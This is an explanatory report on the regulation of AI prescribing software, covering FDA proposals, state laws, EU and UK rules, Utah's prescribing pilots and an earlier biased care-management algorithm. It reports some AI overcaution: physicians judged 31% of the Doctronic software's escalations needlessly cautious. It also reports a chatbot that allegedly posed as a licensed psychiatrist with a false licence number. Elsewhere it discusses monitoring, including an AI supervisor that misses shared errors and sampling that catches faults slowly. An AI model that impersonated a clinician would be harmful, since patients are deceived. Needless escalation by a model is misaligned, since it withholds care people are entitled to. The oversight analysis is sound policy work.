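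The level can also change during use. Arnold & Porter's lawyers note that a chatbot might start with general information and become more directive as the conversation goes on. The FDA is considering whether products for patients need more caution than products for clinicians, because patients are less able to tell when an answer is wrong.

The FDA based its approach to testing before sale partly on how doctors qualify. It conceded that testing every conceivable input might be unreasonable, and DHInsights compares this to medical school, where students aren't tested on every situation they might face in their careers. The FDA's alternative is a competency-based assessment with two parts. In benchmarking, the developer gives the software standard tests of clinical knowledge, reasoning, safety and communication. In clinical confirmation, the developer checks how the software performs with real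 patients' information, perhaps through shadow deployment, in which it runs in a working clinic but nobody acts on its output. Riskier products might need a prospective clinical study.

Shadow deployment could work well for renewals, because researchers could compare the software's decisions with the clinic's and investigate every disagreement. They would learn little about the effects of acting on the software's decisions.

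The FDA also has to choose the standard that software must meet. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency could compare software with either a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care or the median clinician in practice. The choice could decide whether a product reaches the market. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panel would reject 30 of every 1,000 renewals the median clinician approves and 20 of every 1,000 the software approves. The software would do better than the median clinician but still fall short of the panel.

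### Evidence after sale and the FDA's authority

The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would be a large concession. If software makes no dangerous errors in 300 test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean 1,000 dangerous errors in 100,000 renewals. Monitoring would have to find the problem early, and checking only a small sample often misses it.

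Updates add to the difficulty because many products run on another company's language model, which that company may change without asking the device maker. The FDA is considering several controls, including repeated benchmarking and pre-agreed plans for which changes a manufacturer may make and how it will test them. It also suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential technical information with the agency for device makers to cite in their applications.

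The FDA expressly left open whether it has the legal power to do all this. Lenz, a device regulation expert at a law firm, thinks that the proposals for testing before sale fit existing processes but that some of the controls after sale may need new authority. She also says that, in her firm's experience, the FDA has been reluctant to accept less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards, although its own guidance has long allowed this. If it did accept weaker evidence, its power to enforce the promised monitoring would matter a great deal.

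Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that lawyers have also questioned whether the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The concern is reasonable, because states license doctors and a competency assessment resembles a medical licence. Suppose the FDA found a renewal agent competent, but a state medical board considered renewals a task for licensed doctors. The company could probably sell the product in that state, but pharmacies might have no valid prescription to fill. Competency testing would give states better evidence, but they would still make their own decisions.

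None of this is policy yet, and Covington's lawyers warn that formal rules could be months or years away. They point out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but that key guidance took years longer.

### What doctors and companies told the FDA

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging products by how independently they act and how severe the harm could be, but wants the framework refined. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and hospitals, warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access or discourage investment. It also asks the FDA not to stretch the word "device" to cover software outside the legal definition. Granting that request would leave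 some products without any FDA review.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the companies are best placed to evaluate their own products. This is true of the underlying model, which a small clinic cannot test. But a clinic is better placed to notice that its patients are older or sicker than the people in the companies' tests, so the companies cannot do all of the monitoring.

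The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, called for oversight that increases with risk. In October 2026 it released a framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps without waiting for a person. The guiding principle is that an agent may perform clinical functions only if evidence supports its use and it keeps performing well, according to Vaidya's *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (2026). Four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for it. The framework has no legal force, but in it an organisation of doctors sets conditions for agents doing clinical work instead of rejecting the idea. Hospitals could use the questions when deciding which products to buy.

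### ADVOCATE

The US government is also paying for an attempt to get FDA authorization for an autonomous agent. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) chose the teams for its ADVOCATE programme in September 2026. The teams are to build an agent that cares for people with heart failure between visits and can adjust medication, appointments, diet and exercise by itself. ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of the four-year, $62.7 million programme.

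Three companies are developing competing agents. Atman Health is combining a voice interface with a decision engine based on clinical evidence, and Tempus AI is extending an existing patient app. Updoc, the company with the June clearance, is building a system in which a language model talks to the patient, but each proposed action must pass rules written by clinicians before the system carries it out. Of the three designs, Updoc's is the easiest to check in advance because a regulator can read the rules, but the language model can still misunderstand the patient and pass on the wrong facts.

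Stanford University is building a separate AI supervisor to monitor the agents once they are in use. It filters out unusual behaviour, screens the rest against rules, and sends difficult cases to a more expensive program that investigates them and explains each finding. The supervisor can examine every decision, and no clinic could afford to pay doctors to do that.

The supervisor adds less safety if it makes the same mistakes as the agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 40 unsafe recommendations and the supervisor misses 10% of them, so four get through. If 20 of the 40 came from a wrong potassium result that the supervisor also relies on, all 20 get through, along with two of the others, for a total of 22.

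The developers must apply to the FDA within 24 months of receiving their contracts, or around autumn 2028. Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, will run the agents in shadow mode and then in randomised trials across its clinics. Duke University will test them in five health systems and at rural sites. ARPA-H has also hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to evaluate technical performance and patients' outcomes independently of the developers. These plans for gathering evidence are much stronger than those Utah's pilot had at its start. ARPA-H itself estimates that ADVOCATE will save $28 billion a year, but the product does not exist yet.

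ARPA-H intends to work with the FDA throughout to develop rules for this new class of product. State licensing could still limit what the agent does. Raising the dose of a drug within limits set by a clinician fits the UpDoc precedent, but patients with heart failure usually need several drugs, and adding one is an initial prescription. Unless the law changes, a clinician would have to order that drug, perhaps in advance with conditions, or the agent would have to refer the decision to a clinician.

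### Other states

As of December 2026, only Utah appears to have authorised software to issue prescriptions, and doctors there must still review every case in the new acne programme, according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Legislators elsewhere introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July (Tanner, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, 2026). Most of these laws concern chatbots, insurers or mental health, but several affect who may make treatment decisions.

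Delaware has the clearest prohibition. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) reports that a law enacted in April 2026 bars any "nonhuman entity" from holding a licence as a physician, physician assistant or nurse. Its sponsor, Cindy Romer, told legislators that it does not ban AI in health care but ensures that patients know who is treating them and who is accountable (Cape Gazette, *Healthcare AI bill passes unanimously in the House*, 2026). The state is also drafting a law to create a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under supervision and relaxed rules, so it may later allow some of what the licensing law now prevents.

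Idaho and Iowa considered licensing the software itself. Their bills, based on a think tank's model, would have created a Board of Autonomous Medical Practice and several grades of licence, depending on what the AI does and how independently it acts. Companies could have started with a two-year provisional licence. Both legislatures adjourned for the year without passing the bills. H.R. 238 would need a law of this kind to have any effect. A board that can suspend a licence would also offer more continuing control than a one-off approval.

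Other states allow clinicians to use AI in treatment decisions but require a clinician to make the final decision. Texas practitioners may use it for diagnosis and treatment planning within the scope of their licence if they review its output, according to Avalere Health's *State Oversight of AI in Healthcare*. Texas also has a regulatory sandbox, but Manatt Health had found no reported use of it by July. Connecticut has ordered a plan for its own sandbox by January 2028, including a study of whether several states could recognise each other's trials.

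The strictest rules concern mental health. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada, but their laws differ considerably. Colorado and Maine forbid therapists to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or produce treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed. The Tennessee law that Silverboard and colleagues describe forbids companies to advertise AI as a qualified mental health professional. Vermont lets patients use software that a mental health professional has prescribed or recommended. These laws are about therapy, not drugs, but a company that renews psychiatric medicines, as Legion Health does in Utah, could break some of them if its software also counselled patients.

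States may not need new laws to act against prescribing software. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the maker of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, after one of its chatbots allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false licence number. The state argues that the company itself practised medicine without a licence, and it does not have to prove that anyone was hurt to get the court order it seeks. No court had ruled on the claim by July. If Pennsylvania wins, other states could try similar arguments against a company whose software prescribes without permission.

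Congress seems unlikely to remove these differences soon. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but it explicitly exempts laws on how people use AI, which should include medical licensing. Brian Anderson, head of the industry group Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that companies facing 50 sets of rules may decide that smaller states are "not worth it". Some of those states have few doctors and might benefit most from easier renewals.

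### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union also regulates prescribers separately from devices. Member states decide who may prescribe, and EU law on recognising prescriptions across borders defines a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession, which software is not.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa, the lower of two middle classes, or higher. The software is in class III, the highest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Class III also includes closed-loop systems whose own measurements largely determine the treatment, such as automated insulin pumps. Manufacturers of these devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that national authorities designate to assess products. In the US, they apply to the FDA instead.

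The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI in medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Developers will have to manage risks, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it and stop it. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The oversight duty does not require a clinician to approve each dose, so it does not rule out software that adjusts treatment by itself. EU data protection law may be a bigger obstacle, because it restricts significant decisions that software makes alone using health data and usually requires the patient's explicit consent for them.

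In Britain, the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 allow doctors and dentists to prescribe, along with nurses, pharmacists and some other professionals who have the necessary qualifications. The government has added professions to the list by amending the rules, and it would have to do something similar before software could prescribe in its own right. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates the software as a device.

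That agency runs the AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes an exercise that examined how to word the difference between medical and non-medical AI and how to spot early signs that a product has gone beyond its stated purpose. For instance, an app that reminds patients to take their pills might start answering questions about whether to change the dose.

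## The Utah prescribing pilots

Utah also runs a sandbox, but real patients use it and pharmacies fill the prescriptions. In 2024 the state legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it sign regulatory mitigation agreements, which relax specific rules for a supervised trial. Doctronic's agreement, for renewals of common drugs, was the first to cover prescribing. Legion Health followed with psychiatric drugs, and in October 2026 Nolla Health began offering initial prescriptions for acne.

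The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cannot grant an agreement alone, according to its answers to common questions. The agency that regulates the industry must also join, which for prescribing is the Division of Professional Licensing. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes how its staff review a proposal, followed by outsiders with clinical, technical and public health experience. The company supplies a working demonstration for the office to test and attack, a list of the attacks the company has already tried, its customer terms and its insurance policy. This vetting can weed out a badly designed product, but only use by patients can show how well the others work.

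### What Utah agreed not to enforce

Doctronic and the state signed their contract in October 2025, and Deseret News (2026) reported the announcement on 6 January 2026. In the version that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published, the state makes three main concessions. The licensing division will not treat the software's renewals as practising without a licence. The state exempts the software from some duties of telehealth providers, such as keeping a medical record and making it available to the patient. It also will not act against a clinician who is the "named prescriber" on renewals but relied on the software and never dealt with the patient, so in the later phases a renewal can carry the name of a doctor who has not seen the case.

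All other laws stay in force, including privacy law, federal law and the patient's right to sue. The legal position is weakest under federal law. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives regard their software as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and that they would not say whether they had sought FDA permission.

The contract was to last twelve months from signing, so its original term ended in late October 2026. It allows one extension of up to a year, but neither side appears to have announced one. Either side can end the pilot at any time, for any reason.

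### One renewal from start to finish

The 61-year-old woman on lisinopril would first open a free account on Doctronic's website. She has to acknowledge a notice that she is dealing with AI, with details of how the company will use her data and how she can complain to the state. An outside service verifies her identity, partly to stop people from collecting several supplies through several accounts. She then photographs her pill bottle. If the software can't read the label or match the name to hers, it gives her an email address for technical support instead of passing her to a doctor, so a worn label can end the request.

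The software next checks Surescripts, the prescription network, for anything newer. If her clinic raised her dose last month, the change should appear there, but if her doctor told her by phone to stop taking the drug, the network may have no record of it.

The interview has eight parts, and the most important for lisinopril are probably those on other medicines and on recent illness and tests. The software has to ask whether a patient has had the appropriate laboratory tests, but the original contract does not require it to obtain the results. If a blood test showed that her kidneys were failing and nobody told her, she could answer every question honestly and still get a renewal that a doctor with the result would have questioned.

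After the interview, the software applies clinical guidelines and either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor from Doctronic's telehealth service. The patient can also ask for a human at any point. A renewal costs $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review). Doctronic's proposal to the state priced an ordinary video visit at $39. If escalated patients pay the usual price, the company takes in more from an escalation than from a renewal, which would weaken its financial incentive to approve requests.

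The pharmacy receives a prescription marked as coming from an AI system, and the pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The workflow has no step for telling the doctor who originally prescribed the lisinopril, and that doctor may not know the patient is still taking it.

### The formulary

The original formulary has 192 entries. Besides blood pressure drugs, it includes antidepressants, contraceptives, inhalers, statins, glaucoma drops and dementia drugs, as well as vitamins, laxatives and fluoride. In its May 2026 memorandum on the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the formulary excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Becker's also lists pain management drugs as excluded, which presumably means opioids, because ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib are on the formulary.

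The laboratory exclusion is not strict. The list includes levothyroxine, a replacement thyroid hormone, although doctors set its dose by blood tests. Excluding drugs individually also doesn't prevent dangerous combinations. Lisinopril and spironolactone, both on the list, can each raise potassium, and together they can raise it enough to disturb the heart's rhythm. Doctors sometimes prescribe both for heart failure and then test the patient's blood regularly. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the system checks for interactions at every renewal, so it should detect the pair, but it would need a recent potassium result to determine whether the patient can safely continue.

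Pavelle hopes to add some injectables, including the GLP-1 drugs used in diabetes, once the system has proved safe.

### Three phases of review

For the first 250 patients, a physician must approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review every one afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, analyse the escalated cases every quarter and examine the whole system once a year.

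Press accounts describe the phases differently. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, and Becker's describes a threshold for each class of drug instead of one for the whole programme. The arrangements may have changed, because the office's director can amend the plan in writing. A single threshold of 250 patients averages about 1.3 patients for each of the 192 drugs, and common drugs such as lisinopril will account for many of those patients. The software could therefore finish the first phase without a physician having checked any of its renewals for some of the less common drugs. A threshold for each class would reduce that risk.

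Doctronic's contract with the state also requires the company to report how often the software approves a request, how often physicians agree and how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy successfully, but sets no minimum for any of them. This lets the state use its judgement, which is sensible for a new kind of service, but it also lets the state decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results.

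### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published a data sheet on the first five months. Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or a need for new laboratory work, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the other 31% overly cautious.

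Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. The pilot was still in its first phase, which was to cover 250 patients, so the total was probably no more than a few hundred. If there were 250 cases, the 91% would be based on 180 recommendations and consistent with a true rate of roughly 87% to 95%. The 69% would be based on only 70 escalations and consistent with a true rate of about 58% to 80%.

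These percentages can be combined into one agreement rate:

0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69 ≈ 0.85

Physicians therefore agreed with the software in about 85% of all cases. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because both the software and the physicians favoured renewal most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 if two judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. Calculating it requires an assumption about the disputed cases, namely that a physician who disagreed would have made the opposite decision. Scaled to 1,000 cases, the results then look like this:

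| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommends renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Software escalates | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

If the two judged independently but kept the same totals, they would agree in 0.72 × 0.742 + 0.28 × 0.258, or about 61% of cases. So:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.6

By a common rule of thumb, that is on the border between moderate and substantial agreement. A program that recommended renewal for everyone would have agreed with the physicians 74% of the time but had a kappa of 0. The software clearly does better than that, though by less than a headline figure of 91% suggests.

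The most important figure in the table for safety is the 65 requests, about one in 15, in which the software would have renewed a drug but the physician wanted more information first. In the later phases, those renewals would reach the pharmacy without anyone asking for that information.

The state's data sheet also gives a more favorable figure. When a physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, opened with this number and called the results "very reasonable". But the second reviews could raise the agreement rate and not lower it, because they covered only disputed cases. If second physicians had also reviewed the undisputed renewals and objected to 7% of them, to use an invented figure, both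 physicians would have approved only about 85% of the software's recommendations.

The physicians worked for Doctronic, which has a commercial interest in the result. They also judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a hospital stay and the software's questions didn't cover it, the physician wouldn't know about it either and would agree with the software's mistaken renewal. The contract calls for the physicians to assess how accurately the software takes a history, but the published percentages cover only its decisions.

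An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers about the first three months. By then nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the office. Doctronic rated none of the disputed cases above "minor-to-moderate" risk on a published scale. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had left most of those measurements for later phases. An outside security test found potential weaknesses to deliberate attacks, but the office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely.

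The state has since started an independent evaluation, which it was not planning when Mello wrote about the pilot in March. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the Medical Licensing Board, lists outside validation of Doctronic's data among the improvements. It also reports that physicians agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. The published second opinions can't confirm this because they cover only cases in which the first physician had objected. No findings from the independent evaluation appear to be public yet.

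According to ABC News, in July Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. But on 5 October 2026, nine months after the announcement, physicians were still approving every renewal. Either fewer than 250 patients had used the service or the state was not ready to let the company proceed.

### What small samples can show

If none of the 250 patients in Doctronic's first phase comes to serious harm, that result would still be compatible with a true risk of up to about 1.2% per patient. At that risk, the chance of seeing no serious harm in 250 patients is (1 − 0.012)²⁵⁰, or about 5%, and about 1,200 of every 100,000 patients would be seriously harmed. If the second phase also passes without serious harm, for 1,250 patients in all, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%.

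Even those limits depend on someone noticing the harm. Doctronic must report bad outcomes it becomes aware of, but a patient whose kidneys slowly get worse on a renewed drug may not suspect the drug, or may tell only another doctor. Because a physician approves every renewal in the first phase, that phase's safety record reflects the combined performance of the software and the physician.

Sampling in the third phase has a similar limit. If the software handles 1,000 renewals in a month and makes a certain error once in 200, about five patients are affected. Physicians who check 5% see 50 renewals, and the chance that any of the 50 contains the error is:

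1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

Checking 10% of renewals raises the chance of exposing the fault in a given month to 39%. If physicians recognise only half the errors they see, a 5% sample has about a 12% chance. After a year they would have seen 600 renewals, almost certainly including a wrong one, but by then about 60 patients would have received a wrong renewal.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

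On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires clinical judgement about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep renewing without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety.

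State officials refused the next day. Their reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, that the board's role is advisory, and that the board should have acted in a public meeting. It adds that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and suggested many changes. The officials saw no reason to suspend it while a physician was reviewing every decision.

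That answers the board's concern about the first phase but barely addresses the later phases, which are the purpose of the pilot. The board described what a careful renewal involves but not how often patients get one. The office later pointed out that many clinics approve refills from a queue with little individual review.

The board's complaint about consultation is stronger. In its proposal, which forms part of the contract, Doctronic presented the trial as a chance for the state medical board to learn and promised to share its benchmark results with the board. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told ABC News that the state's message was in effect "no, you don't have a say in it". ABC also reported in July that the five people overseeing the programme were AI specialists, none of them doctors. The outside reviewers before launch did include doctors, but the people who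 decide whether the software moves to the next phase may lack medical expertise.

Relations have improved since then. Zach Boyd, the office's director, told Fierce Healthcare that the office had set up a joint working group with the board. The state's slides show an advisory group that includes several clinicians and Michelle Mello, who had criticised gaps in the contract. Other doctors remain worried. In a June letter to the board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, urged it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

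### Medical records and the riskier drugs

Critics had also objected that Doctronic renews drugs without the patient's full medical record. In its memorandum of 6 May, the office set out three options:

- Option A would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment on the first or second visit to the site.
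- Option B would have Doctronic recommend one of these steps. Patients could decline both, and the company would record why.
- Option C would leave the pilot as it was.

The office recommended Option B, arguing that Option A would shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help, such as adults without a primary care provider. But those adults could take the free appointment and then get their renewal. Option A would exclude only patients with no retrievable record who also refused or could not manage an appointment, and nobody knows how many there are. The office made a better argument that Option B would reveal why patients decline the appointment. The state could use those answers to decide whether a stricter rule would be workable.

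The memorandum also proposed new rules for particular drugs, after members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards publicly criticised the formulary. The office wanted to remove flecainide and, by the same reasoning, other drugs for irregular heart rhythms.

Before each refill of the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, or of clopidogrel, which stops platelets from clumping, the software would have to ask the patient about bleeding, stroke symptoms, new painkillers such as ibuprofen or aspirin, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first refill would last only 30 days. The patient would have to see a physician at about 90 days and have a review twice a year after that. Doctronic would also need current laboratory results on file.

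The software could no longer renew short, tapering courses of steroids such as prednisone, and each course would need its own prescription. Patients on long-term prednisone would have to see a physician after 60 days and then every quarter to check their blood sugar, their bones and whether their adrenal glands were still making enough cortisol. The diuretic chlorthalidone would require a blood test around the time of the first refill and a physician's visit at 90 days.

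These rules are much more specific than the original contract and address real dangers, but they are uneven. The memorandum does not name ticagrelor alongside clopidogrel, although ticagrelor is also on the formulary and also stops platelets from clumping. The rules would require a blood test for chlorthalidone but not for hydrochlorothiazide, furosemide or torsemide, three other diuretics on the formulary that can upset the body's salts. The state seems to have responded to the drugs that critics mentioned instead of reviewing the formulary class by class. It later reported in slides that it had removed one drug, clarified the process for certain others and strengthened the medical record requirements.

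### Legion Health's psychiatric renewals

Legion Health's pilot covers a narrower group of drugs. In a briefing on the agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the software may renew maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety, but not controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. The office says shortages of mental health care leave up to 500,000 Utah residents without adequate treatment.

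Legion's software must escalate immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human. Mania shows why a psychiatric renewal isn't always routine. An antidepressant can trigger it in someone with undiagnosed bipolar disorder, and a patient in the early stages may report feeling better than ever. The software would have to recognise that report as a warning rather than proof that the drug is working.

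Legion must also meet minimum agreement rates, which Doctronic's contract doesn't set. A physician reviews the first 250 requests before anything goes to the pharmacy, and Legion passes this stage only if the physician agrees with more than 98% of the software's decisions. That allows at most four disagreements, so a system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have only about a 13% chance of passing. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after any prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy, and agreement must exceed 99%. Monthly random sampling follows. None of Doctronic's published agreement rates is high enough to pass, including the 97% figure, which required only one of two physicians to agree.

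Software cannot meet such strict thresholds in cases where doctors themselves often disagree, such as whether a patient needs another test. If doctors agree with each other only 90% of the time, no software can agree with them 98% of the time. Legion could still pass by taking only straightforward patients and escalating the rest, which would be a safe way to begin. It could also pass if its reviewers became reluctant to object, knowing that a fifth disagreement would delay the company's expansion. Independent reviewers, or a few deliberately faulty test cases, would help show whether reviewers were holding back.

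The two pilots also overlap, because Doctronic's formulary includes the common antidepressants sertraline, escitalopram and fluoxetine, so a patient in Utah could seek a renewal of the same drug from either company. Legion would have to meet a pass mark and stop for any psychiatric warning sign on a specified list, while Doctronic's contract contains only general instructions to escalate complex cases and possible complications. If Legion's precautions are necessary for these drugs, Doctronic should have to follow them too.

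### Initial prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health announced its pilot on 5 October 2026 (ABC News, *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah*, 2026). Its app gives adults initial prescriptions and refills for topical acne drugs. It does not offer pills or treat severe acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

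The app takes photographs of the patient's face and asks structured questions, then selects from treatment plans that the company has approved in advance. It cannot devise its own treatment, which removes one worry about language models, but it can still choose the wrong plan if it misidentifies the skin condition. Rosacea, for example, can look like acne and may need different treatment.

Acne is a sensible place to test initial prescriptions. The patient can see whether the treatment is working, and the usual side effects of creams and gels are irritation and dryness, which normally go away after stopping. The main exception is pregnancy. Doctors advise against some of these drugs during pregnancy, so the app must block or escalate such cases. A good result for acne would not show that software could have started the woman on lisinopril, because her diagnosis depended on blood pressure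 readings and blood tests, she couldn't feel whether the drug was working, and the wrong choice might have harmed her kidneys.

Nolla's stages are shorter than those of the renewal pilots, although starting a drug is usually the harder decision:

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Start and renew acne drugs for the skin |
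| Physician approves every case before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every case after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| Physician reviews a sample | Monthly, 5–10% | Monthly | Weekly |

If none of the 100 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the same calculation as before. Serious harm from acne creams is much rarer than that, so Nolla's first stage mainly tests whether the app chooses suitable treatments. The company says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases. As with Doctronic's 500 urgent-care encounters, the significance of that agreement depends on how often the right answer was simply the standard treatment.

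Utah seems to have learned from Doctronic's contract when it wrote Nolla's, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*. Nolla's twelve-month trial began when its product became available, so the company lost none of it before launch. Nolla may not disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service or sell patients' data, but it may advertise products to people using the app if it labels the advertisements and discloses any sponsorship. Allowing this is questionable because Nolla also chooses their treatment, and a patient might not distinguish a recommended cleanser from the prescription that comes with it.

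Nothing published yet from Utah's pilots describes a prescription that software issued by itself, although several headlines have described the software as prescribing "without a doctor". One of these headlines ran above Constantin (2026), *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, in July, when a physician was still approving each of Doctronic's renewals. Doctronic describes this review in a company essay, *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk*. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, used the phrase for Nolla, whose first 100 patients also need a physician's approval. Patients do not need to see or speak to a doctor, and the headlines describe fairly well what the contracts allow later. But they give the impression that Utah has already tried unsupervised prescribing and that the results so far show how it went.

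Utah approved the pilots, but the contracts state that this is not an endorsement or approval of the companies' technology. Sara Gerke, the law professor who co-wrote the *New England Journal of Medicine* article on autonomous prescribing, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is unclear whether the app in Nolla's pilot is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA permission before launch.

Two more companies joined the programme at about the same time as Nolla, though neither had begun by 8 October. August AI plans to authorise routine refills, and Expect Fitness plans to design pelvic floor exercises for women. The state has asked the licensing board to help it assess about 40 further proposals, and is considering several ways to regulate such software permanently. One would resemble a doctor's career, with an FDA evaluation in place of medical school, then a "digital residency" under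 state monitoring, and then continuing supervision by the licensing division.

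## Recorded failures in treatment and care management

Utah's pilots are small and physicians still check the prescriptions, so the pilots have had little chance to fail. Older systems have affected far more patients, and some of their failures are well documented. One of these systems chose patients for extra care, one advised on cancer treatment, one predicted how long older people would need rehabilitation, and several delivered insulin. A prescribing system could fail in similar ways, although none of these was a language model issuing prescriptions.

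### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US hospitals run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to help choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product through the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the product as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group's Optum division sells.

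The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient would cost the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The algorithm predicted cost well. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than White patients with the same score.

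Both findings can be true because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' biases all reduce the care Black patients receive. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient before the predicted cost was high enough to qualify for extra help. Predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed this, and checking the predictions only against actual costs would not have revealed it. The researchers found the problem because they had the software's inputs and scores as well as the patients' test results.

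They then trained three new scores on the same data, changing only what each one predicted, and looked at the top 3% of patients:

| What the score predicted | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
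| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The paper's best-known estimate is larger, with the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rising from 17.7% to 46.5% if the bias were removed. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, using knowledge of who was actually ill. A real score has to predict illness, so the table is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve.

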